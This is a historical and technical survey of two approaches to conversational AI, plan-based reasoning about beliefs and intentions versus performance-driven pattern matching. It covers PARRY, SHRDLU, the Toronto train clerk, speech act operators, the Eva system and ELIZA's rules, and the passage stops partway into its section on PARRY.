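# Theory-driven and performance-driven approaches to conversational AI, and why the division has lasted

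## Two ways of building a machine that converses

Conversational AI is the branch of computer science concerned with programs that people can talk to in ordinary language, by typing or by speech. Since the 1970s researchers have built such programs in two ways. Some give the program an account of what speakers believe, want, plan and know about the world, and have it work out its replies from that account. Others build in whatever helps the program converse well with real people, usually a very large stock of patterns. Yorick Wilks and Roberta Catizone, in *Human-Computer Conversation* (1999), called this a "dichotomy between theory-driven models and performance driven models" and observed that it persisted.

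Two programs of the 1970s illustrate the two approaches. One, from the University of Toronto, played the clerk at a railway information booth. When a user typed "The 6.15 to Vancouver?", the program answered "Platform 6". Although the user had typed only a noun phrase, the program inferred from its model of travelers' plans that the user needed the platform number. The other, PARRY, was the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby's imitation of a paranoid patient in a veterans' hospital. It matched whatever the user typed against about 6,000 patterns, each linking what one party said to what the other might say next. "Have you been hospitalized before" might bring up "No, this is the first time". The individual answers were unremarkable, but people were impressed that PARRY could go on like this for dozens of turns, adding stock complaints about the Mafia and the bookies at the race track.

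Of the two, only the Toronto program contained anything about what its user was trying to do. Yet by Wilks and Catizone's account, it and its contemporaries had vocabularies of a few dozen words at most, and one word out of place could defeat their grammar. Nobody opened them to the public for unrestricted conversation. PARRY had no grammar and almost no facts about the world, but thousands of people talked with it over the ARPA network, the forerunner of the internet, and many would not believe it was a computer. Wilks and Catizone concluded that PARRY was almost certainly the best conversational program to date, and that only recent entries in the Loebner Prize, a yearly contest in which judges try to tell programs from people, had matched it. They thought nearly thirty years of theory had done little to make conversational programs robust.

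Wilks and Catizone had both worked on each side of the divide. Wilks (1939–2023) read philosophy at Cambridge, where, according to the University of Sheffield's *In Memoriam*, his tutor Margaret Masterman introduced him to Wittgenstein's late philosophy of language. He moved to Sheffield in 1993 and founded its natural language processing group, where he worked with Catizone, a computational linguist and his wife. His book with Afzal Ballim, *Artificial Believers* (1991), is about programs that model the beliefs of other agents, a very pure example of theory-driven work. He and Catizone also helped to build CONVERSE, which by their own description rested on hunches and on no particular research. CONVERSE won the Loebner Prize in 1997, so they were praising a contest they had won. They also wrongly call CONVERSE the first winner from outside the United States. Chris Culy's *Comments on "Human-Computer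 Conversation"* lists a Canadian winner in 1994 and an Australian one in 1996. They give no source for their figures of a few dozen words and thousands of users.

The comparison is also hard on the Toronto researchers because they had set themselves a narrower problem. Perrault, Allen and Cohen wanted a theory of how utterances serve speakers' plans, and in *Speech Acts as a Basis for Understanding Dialogue Coherence* (1978) they deliberately limited the problem to two parties cooperating on a single goal, with two kinds of utterance and no change of topic. In their example, a passenger asks about the 3:15 to Windsor and is told "Gate 8". Wilks and Catizone concede that users could take PARRY's oddest misunderstandings for symptoms, an excuse that a program answering railway questions would not have. Wilks and Catizone's evidence supports the claim that nobody had yet built a program that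 could both understand its users and sustain a long conversation. It gives weaker support to the claim that theory had been a waste of effort, since the theorists had hardly tried to sustain long conversations.

### Terms

The theory-driven vocabulary comes largely from the philosophy of language and from AI research on planning. A speech act is something a person does by speaking, such as requesting, informing or promising. A sentence's form is a poor guide to which speech act it performs. *Plans, Inference, and Indirect Speech Acts* (Allen and Perrault, 1979) lists six sentences that can all be requests for the salt, among them "Is the salt near you?" and "John asked me to ask you to pass the salt." Plan recognition means working out a speaker's goal, and the steps towards it, from what the speaker says. For example, a customer asks a butcher where the advertised steaks are, and the butcher,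 seeing that the customer means to buy some, asks how many. *Some background on Dialogue Management and Conversational Speech for dialogue systems* (Wilks, Catizone and colleagues, 2010) uses this old example to introduce plan-based systems. It also describes the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, in which an agent keeps separate records of how it believes the world is, how it wants the world to be, and what it has decided to do about the difference.

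In practical systems, slot filling means running a conversation by collecting the values that a form needs. Piwek (2017), in *Dialogue with computers*, works through a telephone call to a train timetable service that Philips ran in the 1990s, where the form had blanks for departure, destination and time. The caller asks for a connection from Hamburg to Munich, which fills two slots. The program then asks when the caller would like to go from Hamburg to Munich, repeating the cities to check that it has them right. It mishears the day, the caller corrects it, and it looks up the train only when every slot has a confirmed value. The program's dialogue state is its running record of the conversation, including what the parties have asked, settled or left open. Common ground is what the parties take each other to have understood and accepted. Traum, in *Computational Approaches to Dialogue*, points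 out that many early systems treated a remark as common ground as soon as someone made it, whereas people often signal how much they have understood and stop to repair the conversation when something has gone wrong.

A corpus is a large collection of recorded text or speech used to study language or train systems. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and usually trained further to answer people. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A model with a perplexity of ten predicts text about as well, on average, as guessing among ten equally likely words.

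### Aim, form and source

Wilks and Catizone divided the work of their own day into more than two camps. Much of their list comes from AI: models of each speaker's beliefs, knowledge and plans; models that leave out the individual speakers and track the focus of the talk and the repair of its failures; scripts for stock situations, in the manner of Roger Schank; and schemes that classify each utterance as a speech act and draw inferences upwards from there. The list also includes sociologists' non-statistical descriptions of how turns follow one another in real conversations, and the networks of permitted moves that engineers built from such descriptions. Two further approaches are counts, taken from corpora, of which kinds of turn tend to follow which, and pattern matching, which includes both PARRY and CONVERSE.

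The list ends with a full treatment of dialogue that a machine would derive automatically from corpora, which Culy's notes label "Nirvana (not obtained yet)". Wilks and Catizone thought that suitable corpora of English had only just appeared, and hoped for the kind of change that statistical methods had already brought to machine translation.

It is not obvious how to apply the two-way split to this list. I think any such list would pose the same problem, even with tidier categories, because "theory-driven versus performance-driven" combines three contrasts that don't always coincide.

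One difference is whether the work aims to explain conversation or to produce it. The Toronto researchers wanted to explain it. Litman and Allen's *A Plan Recognition Model for Clarification Subdialogues* (1984) reprints an exchange that a colleague in the field had recorded at a Toronto station, in which a passenger says only "The eight-fifty to Montreal?" and the human clerk names the gate. A program that reproduces this exchange tests a theory of why the clerk's answer makes sense. In 1979, Richard Power took the same attitude to his two programs, John and Mary, which negotiate a plan for getting John through a bolted door. In a passage that Piwek quotes, Power wrote that the model would have done its job if it exposed the limits of its own ideas and so helped someone towards a better theory. A program can do that while conversing rather badly, but a program built for the public to use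 cannot succeed that way.

PARRY does not fit neatly into this division. According to *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022), its purpose was to help researchers and therapists understand patients, and *A Review of Dialogue Systems* (2021) likewise says it was built to study schizophrenia. Colby was therefore trying to explain an illness rather than conversation.

The division between theory-driven and performance-driven work is easy to confuse with the distinction between simulations and interfaces, which Staffan Larsson drew in *Dialogue Systems* (2005) and Traum adopts. Designers of a simulation try to make it converse as a human would, while designers of an interface want it to serve its user efficiently and do not mind if it sounds unlike a person. Both are ways of producing conversation, and a simulation, such as an entry for the Loebner Prize, need not explain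 anything.

Another contrast is whether a program's knowledge is explicit or implicit. Knowledge is explicit when someone could point to the place in the program that states it. The Toronto notation, for instance, has one formula for a passenger who believes that the train has some gate or other and a different formula for a passenger who knows which gate. Knowledge is implicit when it affects the replies without being stated anywhere in the program. PARRY's patterns about hospitals produced sensible answers, but no line of the program recorded what a hospital is. PARRY was also partly explicit, since it kept variables for "fear" and "anger" that changed during the conversation and chose from a set of hostile replies when anger was high. Wilks and colleagues cautioned in 2010 that any dialogue system can in the end run as a finite-state machine, a device that steps from one numbered condition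 to the next, so the contrast lies more in how designers think out a system than in the resulting code.

Finally, people may write a system's knowledge, or a program may learn it from data. People wrote the knowledge in both PARRY and SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's 1972 program that discussed a set of blocks on a table top. Colby's group built up PARRY's patterns by hand over a long period, so a system that uses patterns need not be data-driven. Wilks and Catizone encourage the opposite impression a little by treating PARRY as the forebear of their own "big data, small program".

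The statistical dialogue managers that Traum surveys combine the two approaches in the opposite way. The program keeps an explicit dialogue state, often assigning a probability to each possible state because the speech recognizer may have made a mistake. The designers choose a reward, such as points for a completed booking, and the program learns by trial and error, with real or simulated users, which move earns the most reward in each state.

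| System | Aim | Form of knowledge | Source of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHRDLU (1972) | Mainly to explain how language, reasoning and knowledge of the world fit together | Explicit | People wrote it |
| PARRY (1971) | To model an illness by producing a patient's talk | Mostly implicit in patterns, with explicit levels of fear and anger | People wrote it |
| Toronto train clerk (1978–79) | To explain | Explicit beliefs, goals and plans | People wrote it |
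| Statistical dialogue manager (2000s) | To produce | Explicit dialogue state | People usually design the state; the program learns how to act on it |
| LLM (2020s) | To produce | Implicit in the network's numerical weights | Learned from text, then from further training |

SHRDLU and the Toronto clerk have the same profile, and the LLM differs from them in every column. A single dichotomy would be enough if these were the only three systems, but PARRY and the statistical manager each depart from it in a different way.

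The theory-driven approach builds a conversational system on an explicit account of what speakers believe, want, plan and know about the world. The performance-driven approach builds a system to talk well with real people, however it works internally. The first definition concerns what the system contains and the second concerns how its builders judge it, so one system could meet both. The statistical manager comes close. Wilks and Catizone wanted CONVERSE to meet both too, and planned to strengthen its simple database of personal facts with Wilks's model of other agents' beliefs. The division therefore comes from how researchers have worked rather than from any requirement of design.

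Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT published ELIZA, which turned its users' sentences back on them like a psychotherapist, in 1966. PARRY followed in 1971 and SHRDLU in 1972, and in 1973 Vint Cerf published a conversation between ELIZA and PARRY that he had arranged over the ARPA network. The late 1970s brought the Toronto clerk and a program by Barbara Grosz that discussed how to assemble a water pump. GUS, a travel agent program from Xerox to which Piwek traces the main ideas of slot filling, dates from the same period. The Loebner Prize began in 1991, and CONVERSE won it in 1997. The Philips timetable service was answering calls by 1995, and Wilks and Catizone published their diagnosis in 1999. Around 2000, researchers began to treat dialogue as a decision problem whose solution a system could learn, and by 2007 they had extended the method to systems that cannot be certain what the user said. Apple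 put Siri on its phones in 2011. When Piwek surveyed the field in 2017, Siri and its rivals still worked much as the Philips service had, by finding the task and filling its slots, and systems that could form a joint plan with their users were still confined to the laboratory. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, which gave the general public an LLM to talk to, and by 2026 LLMs had become the usual basis for conversational systems.

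## Conversation as reasoning about beliefs and plans

A good answer often depends on something the other person never mentioned. Theory-driven researchers concluded that a program can give such answers only if it has a model of the things left unmentioned, and they began with worlds small enough to model almost completely.

Winograd's SHRDLU controlled a simulated robot arm that moved colored blocks, pyramids and a box on a table. The program stored the position of every object and procedures for rearranging them. If a user told it to grasp the pyramid when there were several, it replied that it did not understand which one the user meant. It also recorded the goals behind each movement. When a user asked why it had done something, it gave the goal that step served, and the user could keep asking why until it answered that the user had asked it to. SHRDLU generated these explanations from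 its record, so Winograd did not have to write them in advance.

Grosz's program dealt with assembly work. In the exchange that Wilks and Catizone give, a user types "Attach the platform to the pump" and the program replies "Where are the bolts?" Nobody had mentioned bolts, but the program's description of the task included them. Wilks and Catizone call the object a water pump. Cohen (2018), in *Back to the Future for Dialogue Research*, says it was an air compressor and that the system instructed the user rather than taking orders. His version is probably more accurate, because he had been working on dialogue since the 1970s. In both versions, the question about the bolts comes from a model of the task.

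These programs modeled objects and tasks much more fully than they modeled the user. The Toronto group, which included Cohen as a student, set out to model the user.

### Speaking as a step in a plan

The group started from an existing kind of planning program. In STRIPS, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971, each action is an "operator" with preconditions, which must be true before the action, and effects, which are true after it. The planner works backwards from the goal. It finds an action whose effect is the goal, takes that action's unmet preconditions as new goals, and repeats this until it reaches an action it can perform immediately.

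Cohen and Perrault (1979), in *Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts*, proposed to treat speaking as one more action. Moving a block changes where the block is, and making a request changes what somebody believes. Every operator in their system also has a "want" precondition, since nobody deliberately does a thing without wanting to. That precondition brings language into the plan. When a planner needs someone else to act, it has to bring about the wanting, and it can do so by talking. With S for the speaker, H for the hearer and BEL for "believes", their two basic speech acts come out like this:

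```
REQUEST(S, H, ACT)
  can-do precondition:  S BEL (H CANDO ACT)
  want precondition:    S BEL (S WANT this request)
  effect:               H BEL (S BEL (S WANT ACT))

INFORM(S, H, P)
  can-do precondition:  S BEL P
  want precondition:    S BEL (S WANT this inform)
  effect:               H BEL (S BEL P)
```

A statement lets the hearer know what the speaker thinks, and a request lets the hearer know what the speaker wants, but the hearer may still disagree or refuse. Acceptance takes a separate step in each case. CONVINCE takes the hearer from believing that the speaker believes P to believing P. CAUSE-TO-WANT takes the hearer from believing "the speaker wants me to do this" and "I can do this" to wanting to do it.

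Suppose the planner wants John out of the room. John will be outside if he moves there, and he will move if he wants to. CAUSE-TO-WANT would make him want to move if he believes the planner wants him to, and a REQUEST would give him that belief. The planner believes that John is in the room and able to leave, so it can make the request.

In 1969, the philosopher John Searle listed the conditions for a proper request. One was that it should not be obvious that the hearer would do the thing anyway. Cohen and Perrault did not have to write this condition into their definition, because it follows from sensible planning. If the planner already believes that John wants to leave, the want precondition of his moving is already true, and the planning stops before it reaches a request.

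Cohen and Perrault also used the plans to find mistakes in their definitions. Their first version of REQUEST had an extra precondition, that the speaker thinks the hearer believes the act is possible. Stating a want had no such precondition, so "Please open the door" and "I want you to open the door" came out as slightly different moves, even though people use them for the same reasons. They therefore moved the precondition to CAUSE-TO-WANT, a step in the plans for both sentences.

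Questions gave more trouble. Since people can request any action, and informing is an action, a question ought to be a request to inform. But INFORM needs a particular proposition. A passenger who wanted to ask for the gate would have to put the gate number into the request, and so would have to know the answer before asking. The repair was a new operator, INFORMREF, for telling someone the value of a description. Kane (2021), in *Management of Open-Domain Dialogue for Virtual Conversational Agents*, sets out its precondition, which for a station clerk amounts to

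> ∃y CLERK BEL (the gate = y)

or, in words, "there is some value that the clerk believes the gate to be". Because the "there is" stands outside the clerk's belief, the passenger can hold this formula to be true without knowing the value. That is the state of mind of anyone who sensibly asks anyone anything, and a program that stores only a list of known facts has no way to record it.

The weakest parts are the linking steps. Cohen and Perrault admit that CAUSE-TO-WANT "trivializes the process". Under it, anyone who learns that you want something done, and can do it, now wants to do it. CONVINCE makes people just as easy to persuade. Cohen and Perrault also left out obligations and feelings. A clerk whose job is to help passengers may behave roughly like this, but most people in most conversations do not.

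### From the question to the platform number

Cohen and Perrault had described how to plan an utterance. A clerk answering a passenger has to work back from the utterance to the plan, and James Allen and Perrault published a full method for this in 1980. Kane gives its rules in pairs, one for building a plan and one for inferring it. People building a plan go from wanting a result to wanting an action that produces it, and from wanting an action to wanting its preconditions. An observer can reverse these steps. If a passenger wants to do something, the passenger probably wants its effect. If the passenger wants some precondition to hold, the passenger probably wants to do whatever it makes possible. The program chains these inferences forward from what the passenger said, builds plans backward from what passengers usually want, and looks for a place where the two chains join.

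The method would handle the question "The 6.15 to Vancouver?" roughly as follows. People come to an information booth for information, so the clerk program assumes that the passenger wants it to inform them of something about the 6.15. Informing someone of a fact results in their knowing it, so the program infers that the passenger wants to know some fact about that train. This inference alone is not enough to choose an answer, because there are many facts about any train.

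The other chain starts from the few things people at a station want, mainly to board a train or to meet one. The words "to Vancouver" fit boarding better, since someone meeting a train would more likely name the city it was coming from. To board the 6.15, the passenger must be on the right platform at the right time, and so must know the platform and the time. Both are facts about the 6.15 that a passenger might want to know, so the two chains join here.

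Next the program looks for obstacles, which Allen and Perrault define as goals that the speaker cannot easily achieve without help. The passenger has just named the departure time, so the time is not an obstacle, but nothing suggests that the passenger knows the platform. The program adopts the goal of removing that obstacle and plans an INFORMREF, which produces the reply "Platform 6". Without the check for obstacles, it might have replied that the train leaves at 6.15, which the passenger already knows.

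The same rules separate readings that a program that considers only literal meaning would confuse. Allen and Perrault's example is "Do you know when the Windsor train leaves?" The passenger may only be asking whether the clerk knows, in which case a clerk who adds the time is volunteering it. Or the passenger may intend the clerk to infer that the passenger wants the time, which makes the question in effect a request for it. If the clerk can't supply the time, a plain "no" answers the yes-or-no question, but a request calls for some explanation. To draw this distinction, Allen and Perrault gave each rule a second version, which covers inferences that the speaker intends the hearer to make.

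The best evidence for the planning theory is its explanation of why some sentences cannot be used indirectly. "I want the salt" can serve as a request for the salt, but "Do I want the salt?" cannot. Linguists had tried to capture such facts with rules that paired each literal form with an indirect use. In *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts*, Perrault and Allen objected that those rules do not explain why some forms are missing. On their account, "Do I want the salt?" fails because speakers do not learn their own wishes by asking someone else, so the question is not a step in any sensible plan. "Does he want to pass the salt?" is a sensible question, but the answer does not help the speaker get the salt. The argument extends to statements, where "Do you know that the train is late?" can tell the listener that it is, while "Do you believe that the train is late?" cannot. Perrault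 and Allen's program handled all the examples in their paper, though they had chosen those examples. Still, a few general assumptions about rational people explain a good deal here, whereas a collection of patterns, however large, would only record which sentences occur.

### Longer conversations and lasting goals

In conversations longer than a passenger's question and a clerk's answer, people digress, interrupt themselves and return to the point. Barbara Grosz and Candace Sidner's *Attention, Intentions, and the Structure of Discourse* (1986) addresses this by distinguishing three structures in any stretch of talk. The linguistic structure is the grouping of utterances into segments, some inside others. The intentional structure consists of the purposes behind the segments and the relations between them. One purpose may serve a larger one, or people may have to satisfy it before they can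 turn to the next. The attentional state is a changing record of what the parties have in mind, which Grosz and Sidner modeled as a stack. Starting a segment puts a new collection of objects on top, and finishing the segment removes it.

Suppose an apprentice fitting a pump asks where the wrench is, gets the answer, and then says "OK, it's on". "It" is the pump, although the wrench was mentioned last, so a program that looked only for the most recent noun would get this wrong. On Grosz and Sidner's account, the question about the wrench was a separate segment whose purpose served the fitting of the pump. Once the apprentice had the answer, the wrench came off the stack and the pump was on top again. Grosz and Sidner also held that the range of possible purposes for a segment is unlimited, so a program could not simply choose from a fixed list.

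The Toronto work also lacked any account of persistence. Its agents had wants, but nothing in the notation said how long a want lasts, and an agent that forgot its goal after one attempt would have broken no rule. Cohen and Hector Levesque dealt with this in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990). Their central notion is the persistent goal. Cohen and Galescu (2023), in *Eva*, restate its definition, which in the notation used above for speech acts comes to

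> PGOAL(X, P, Q) = (X GOAL ◇P) ∧ ¬(X BEL P) ∧ { [ (X BEL P) ∨ (X BEL □¬P) ∨ ¬(X BEL Q) ] BEFORE ¬(X GOAL ◇P) }

Here ◇ means "at some time", □ means "always", ¬ is "not", ∧ is "and", and ∨ is "or". The agent X has chosen that P will come true at some time, and does not believe that it is true yet. Under the long last part, X may drop the goal only after coming to believe that P is now true or can never be true, or after ceasing to believe Q, the reason for the goal. The 1990 version was slightly stricter, since X had to believe that Q was false. An intention is then a persistent goal to have done some action.

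If X tries to bring about P and fails, none of the three conditions for dropping the goal is met. P is still false, X has no ground for thinking it impossible, and the reason for pursuing it still holds. So X keeps the goal and has to find another way to achieve it. The formula alone does not make X act, since an idle agent could keep a goal forever without violating it. Cohen and Levesque needed further conditions to show that a persistent goal leads to planning and action. The definition does, however, give programmers a test of commitment they can implement, including when an agent should stop.

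### Cohen's case against chatbots and forms

By 2018 the usual way to build a chatbot was to train a neural network on a large corpus of human conversations. Cohen objected that this offers a method for "*imitating* a dialogue but not for *participating* in one". He quotes a 2015 network that gave its job as lawyer, then as doctor when the user rephrased the question. Another, from 2018, answered a remark about a vegetarian burger by praising a clothes shop and recommending the lemonade. He saw a deeper fault in Google's suggested email replies, which might read perfectly well but still leave the user to supply the intention. For Cohen, taking part in a dialogue means trying to achieve something by what one says, and trying again if that fails, as long as success still seems possible.

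This charge is partly out of date. The two exchanges come from networks that were tiny by present standards, and a 2026 LLM agent that can use tools will normally notice that a step has failed and try another. The remaining claim is that the retrying has to come from an intention inside the system. Whether retrying is good evidence of an intention or only more imitation depends on one's view of what intentions are. Cohen's position paper takes its definition from Cohen and Levesque's 1990 work and from the philosopher Michael Bratman, without arguing for it over other views, and reports that the neural chatbots of the day failed to meet it.

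Cohen's criticism of slot filling is more concrete. A slot-filling program asks "What time do you want to eat?" and expects an answer like "7pm". It typically can't use "not before 7pm" or "the earliest time available", which are conditions on the answer. He made up a restaurant booking to show what else goes wrong. The user asks for a table for four on Monday at the closest good restaurant to a certain theater. When the program asks what time, the user asks for the earliest time available. The program offers 6 pm, which the user calls too early, and then 7 pm, which the user accepts. After the booking, the user asks whether the program can let Sharon know, and the program asks for Sharon's phone number.

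Hardly any turn in this dialogue fits a slot-filling form. The user answers a question with a question. The program proposes times and the user accepts or rejects them, so they fill the slot together, whereas the usual design assumes that the user fills it alone. "Can you let Sharon know?" is worded as a question about ability but is a request, and neither speaker names the booking that Sharon is to be told about. A planner can handle this dialogue more easily because its goal is to find out when the user wants to eat, and any exchange that achieves this is acceptable.

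Cohen invented this conversation and gives no figures for how often real callers talk this way, though it does sound like an ordinary phone call. In 2020 Allen, who had by then worked on several planning systems at Rochester, reached much the same general conclusion with Galescu and other colleagues in *Conversational Agents for Complex Collaborative Tasks*. They argued that the techniques behind Siri and Alexa worked for very simple tasks but were unlikely to extend to solving hard problems together with a machine. An LLM of 2026 can handle Cohen's restaurant booking without a slot-filling form or a planner. The example is still an argument against slot filling, but it no longer shows that a program needs explicit plans.

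### Eva

Cohen responded by building a working plan-based system, which he offered in his 2021 talk *Back to the Future for Dialogue Systems* as an "existence proof" that the approach was viable. He and Lucian Galescu described the system, Eva, at length in 2023. Eva comes from the company Openstream, speaks through an animated face, and has a planner at its center.

Cohen and Galescu wrote Eva's core in Prolog, a logic programming language. Eva stores beliefs, persistent goals and intentions as formulas, both its own and those it attributes to the user. Each time the user speaks, the program assumes that the user wants the normal effect of that speech act, infers the plan behind it, and checks the plan for obstacles. It then adopts the user's goals, unless they conflict with its own, and plans how to achieve them. Eva builds its plans during the conversation, whereas most BDI agents choose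 among plans written in advance.

In the main example, a user asks whether there are any Covid vaccination centers nearby. Eva infers that the user wants to know which ones, then that the user wants to go there, then that the user wants a vaccination, since that is what people do at such places. It names a pharmacy and gives the route. A vaccination is possible only if the pharmacy has vaccine, so Eva asks the pharmacy whether it does. It must also know whether the user is eligible, so it asks the user's age. The user asks why. Eva explains that it needs to determine eligibility, apologizes for asking again, and repeats the question. It does so because it still doesn't know the user's age, and its goal of finding out is persistent. When it later asks for a date and the user says "Monday the earliest time available", Eva looks up the earliest time available that day and offers 9 am.

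Eva's explanations are probably the most persuasive part of the system. To answer "why do you ask?", Eva follows its plan upwards from the question. The nearest goal is to know the user's age, but the user is already aware of that goal. The topmost goal, vaccination, is too remote to explain much. Eva therefore chooses the lowest goal that the user does not already know about, which is to establish eligibility. Like SHRDLU half a century earlier, Eva has a record of its reasons because it used them to decide what to do.

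The rule about giving up also helps Eva recover when an action fails. If a credit card company refuses a card because it is over its limit, Eva marks charging that card as impossible and abandons that intention. The goal of completing the purchase remains, so Eva asks for another card, whereas a program that could only retry would keep submitting the same one.

All this shows that the pieces fit together, but not how well Eva performs. Cohen and Galescu considered competitive evaluation premature, and reported no success rates, response times or trials with members of the public. They added an epilogue on ChatGPT, which OpenAI released after they had written the rest. In their conversation with it, ChatGPT described plan-based systems as following a predetermined script, accepted a correction, and then repeated the mistake in the next paragraph. They concluded that an inconsistent system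 cannot be said to understand. This was one informal conversation with an early model, and the error was understandable, since Cohen and Galescu themselves mention researchers whose "plan-based" systems do follow scripts.

*An Explainable Collaborative Dialogue System using a Theory of Mind* (Cohen, Galescu and Shvo, 2024) is a later, retitled version of the paper, with Maayan Shvo added as an author. Openstream has since obtained a US patent on the method, and Smart Customer Service's *A New Class of Multimodal AI Agents Can Plan, Reason, and Explain* repeats the company's claim that Eva converses without a script or hallucinations. The absence of a script fits the design, but the absence of hallucinations, meaning confident false statements, would need to be tested.

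### What the approach costs

Supporters of this approach argue that writing the knowledge takes limited work because dialogue works the same way in every field. On their account, the rules for asking, informing and repairing need to be written only once, and a new application needs only a description of its own actions. Eva's definition of making an appointment takes just a few lines, which give the people involved, the effect, and the condition that an appointment must be available. Cohen and Galescu also cite work at IBM by Christian Muise and colleagues, who found that describing actions and letting a planner combine them takes less writing than scripting every step of a conversation.

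That comparison is with scripts. The planner does worse against a system trained on text, which starts with a great deal of general knowledge that nobody wrote out for it. Somebody has to tell Eva that people go to vaccination centers for vaccinations, that a pharmacy knows its own stock, and that users know their own birthdays. Cohen and Galescu say they are agnostic about where the knowledge for a new field should come from, and they list a tool for entering it among the things still to be built. Hand-written rules are also easy to get wrong. In their own paper, the eligibility rule for essential workers applies below the age of 55 in one passage and below 50 in another.

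The search is harder in principle. Perrault and Allen wrote that several inference rules could usually apply at once and that none guaranteed a valid conclusion. Someone who asks about a train may want to board it, meet it, avoid it or settle a bet. Allen and Perrault's program used ratings to control the search. By Kane's account, each candidate plan started at 1, lost points if it included an action whose preconditions were false, and gained points if it matched an expected goal. The program always extended the plan with the highest rating. This worked at a station because the exchanges were short and the goals few. Without a short list of goals, the backward half of the search would have no starting point.

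Eva attaches a probability to each inferred goal, which falls as the chain of inference gets longer. If each step lowered the probability by a tenth of its value, five steps would reduce a certainty to about 0.59. Below a threshold of 0.6, Eva asks the user, as people do when they are unsure, so in the example it asks whether the user would like a vaccination. The longest inferences, which make the approach impressive, are therefore also the most likely to end in a question. Cohen and Galescu say that Eva runs in real time, which answers the objection that the logic of intention is too complex to use. They leave open how probabilities should work for beliefs about other people's beliefs.

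The small vocabularies of 1970s systems seem to be the strongest evidence against the theorists, but they are also the problem theorists have handled best, by borrowing neural methods. Eva's parser is a neural network pre-trained on text in many languages and then trained further on sentences paired with logical formulas. To make these pairs, a program generates stilted sentences from the formulas, and crowd workers and machines rephrase them in natural English. Cohen and Galescu reason that wording varies far more than the structure of dialogue, so learning should be used to handle wording. They do not let an LLM decide what Eva says, because an LLM alone has no access to what the system is trying to convey. Other researchers have since combined BDI agents and LLMs more closely.

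Some theorists did face the public, contrary to Wilks and Catizone's picture of them. By the mid-1990s David Sadek and colleagues had built ARTIMIS on a variant of Cohen and Levesque's logic. According to Cohen and Galescu, it was a deployed system that helped callers find services on the French Audiotel telephone network and coped with many speech recognition errors. It covered a single subject, and planners still do best when limited to one.

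Cohen and Galescu ask readers to assume that Eva's borrowed parser produces a proper logical form, and everything Eva does afterwards depends on it. If the logical form is wrong, the planner will reason correctly towards a goal that the user does not have. Cohen and Galescu tried their opening question about vaccination centers on the hand-built parser of a rival planning system from Allen's group, and that parser misinterpreted the word "nearby".

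## Large sets of hand-written patterns

A planner such as Eva's can run only after a parser has turned the user's sentence into a correct logical form. Pattern-matching programs skip that step. They look for words they have a rule for and ignore the rest, so they can often reply sensibly to a sentence they cannot parse. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA did this in the mid-1960s with a few dozen keywords.

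### ELIZA

In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) compared his program to a foreigner with a good ear and very little English. The foreigner hears "I am very unhappy these days", understands only "I am", but still asks an apt question, "How long have you been very unhappy these days?"

ELIZA does the same with lists of rules. Every list starts with a keyword. Under the keyword come decomposition rules, which are templates that cut a sentence into numbered parts. Each decomposition rule has its own reassembly rules, which build a reply from those parts. A 0 in a template stands for any number of words, including none. Here is what happens to a compliment whose only keyword is "you":

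```
input                    You are very helpful
after swapping pronouns  I are very helpful
first template           (0 I REMIND YOU OF 0)    fails
second template          (0 I ARE 0)              matches
numbered parts           1 = nothing, 2 = I, 3 = are, 4 = very helpful
reassembly rule          (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I AM 4)
output                   WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I AM VERY HELPFUL
```

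The program swaps "you" and "I" as it scans the sentence, which is why the template contains the ungrammatical "I are". Each time the template matches, the program uses the next reassembly rule, and it repeats a rule only after it has used them all.

Many sentences contain several keywords, so keywords have ranks. In "I know everybody laughed at me", both "I" and "everybody" might be keywords. Weizenbaum ranked "everybody" higher because people who say it usually have somebody specific in mind, and the program can then ask who that is. He pointed out that such rules rest on hypotheses about the world, and that a whole script is, loosely, a model of part of the world.

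When a sentence has no keyword, ELIZA can reply with a stock remark such as "Please go on" or, more effectively, return to something the user said earlier. Whenever "my" is the highest-ranking keyword, the program transforms a copy of the sentence and stores it for later. In the published conversation, the user types the single word "Bullies", and ELIZA asks whether this has anything to do with the boyfriend who made the user come. The user had mentioned him many lines earlier. The program had found no keyword in "Bullies" and printed the oldest sentence in its store, though the reply looks like insight.

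The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried held about 50 keywords. So few were enough to keep a conversation going because he had the program play a psychotherapist. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a purpose in asking, whereas anyone else who said it would seem not to know what a boat was.

For decades people knew ELIZA mainly through imitations in other programming languages. In 2021 Jeff Shrager, who had written one of those imitations, and the MIT archivist Myles Crowley found a printout of the original code among Weizenbaum's papers. Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) describe in *ELIZA Reanimated* how they got it to run in December 2024 on an emulated IBM 7094, the machine Weizenbaum had used. With the script from the 1966 paper, it reproduced the published conversation almost exactly. They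 had to change "I'm" to "I am" in one sentence, and another sentence produced the reply "= DIT", because the printout came from an earlier version that lacked some of the rule types in the paper. They also found that a number in the input, as in "you are 999 today", would crash the program.

ELIZA's code contained a complete teaching mode, which Weizenbaum had barely mentioned in print. By typing a plus sign, a user could add rules, change them and alter their ranks in the middle of a conversation. Lane and colleagues tried it by adding a rule for "hi". ELIZA answered "hi there you fun program you" with "HELLO FROM THERE I FUN PROGRAM I", because it swaps pronouns wherever they occur. It answered "Hi to all my friends" with only "YOUR FRIENDS", because "my" outranked "hi", and they had to raise the new rule's rank before it worked. One of Weizenbaum's own rules answered "your spoon is too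 big" with "WHAT ABOUT YOUR OWN SPOON IS TOO BIG". Adding a rule took a few seconds, but it was much harder to predict which sentences it would match and which other rules it would conflict with.

Shrager argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) that Weizenbaum wanted a platform for research on conversation between people and machines, and did not intend to invent the chatbot. The 1966 paper supports this, since its stated aim is to make readers think less of the program by showing them how it works. ELIZA is still an ancestor of the performance-driven approach because of its method and its effect on people, an effect Weizenbaum found rather worrying.

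### PARRY

Colby's PARRY played a patient. Unlike a program playing a therapist, it could not get by on asking questions, so it needed material of its own and a way of deciding when to use it. Colby and Hilf (1972), in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients...*, postulated that a person in what they called the paranoid mode first scans every remark for malevolence. PARRY does the same, so when the interviewer types a sentence, which can be anything, the program first has to determine what the interviewer intends.

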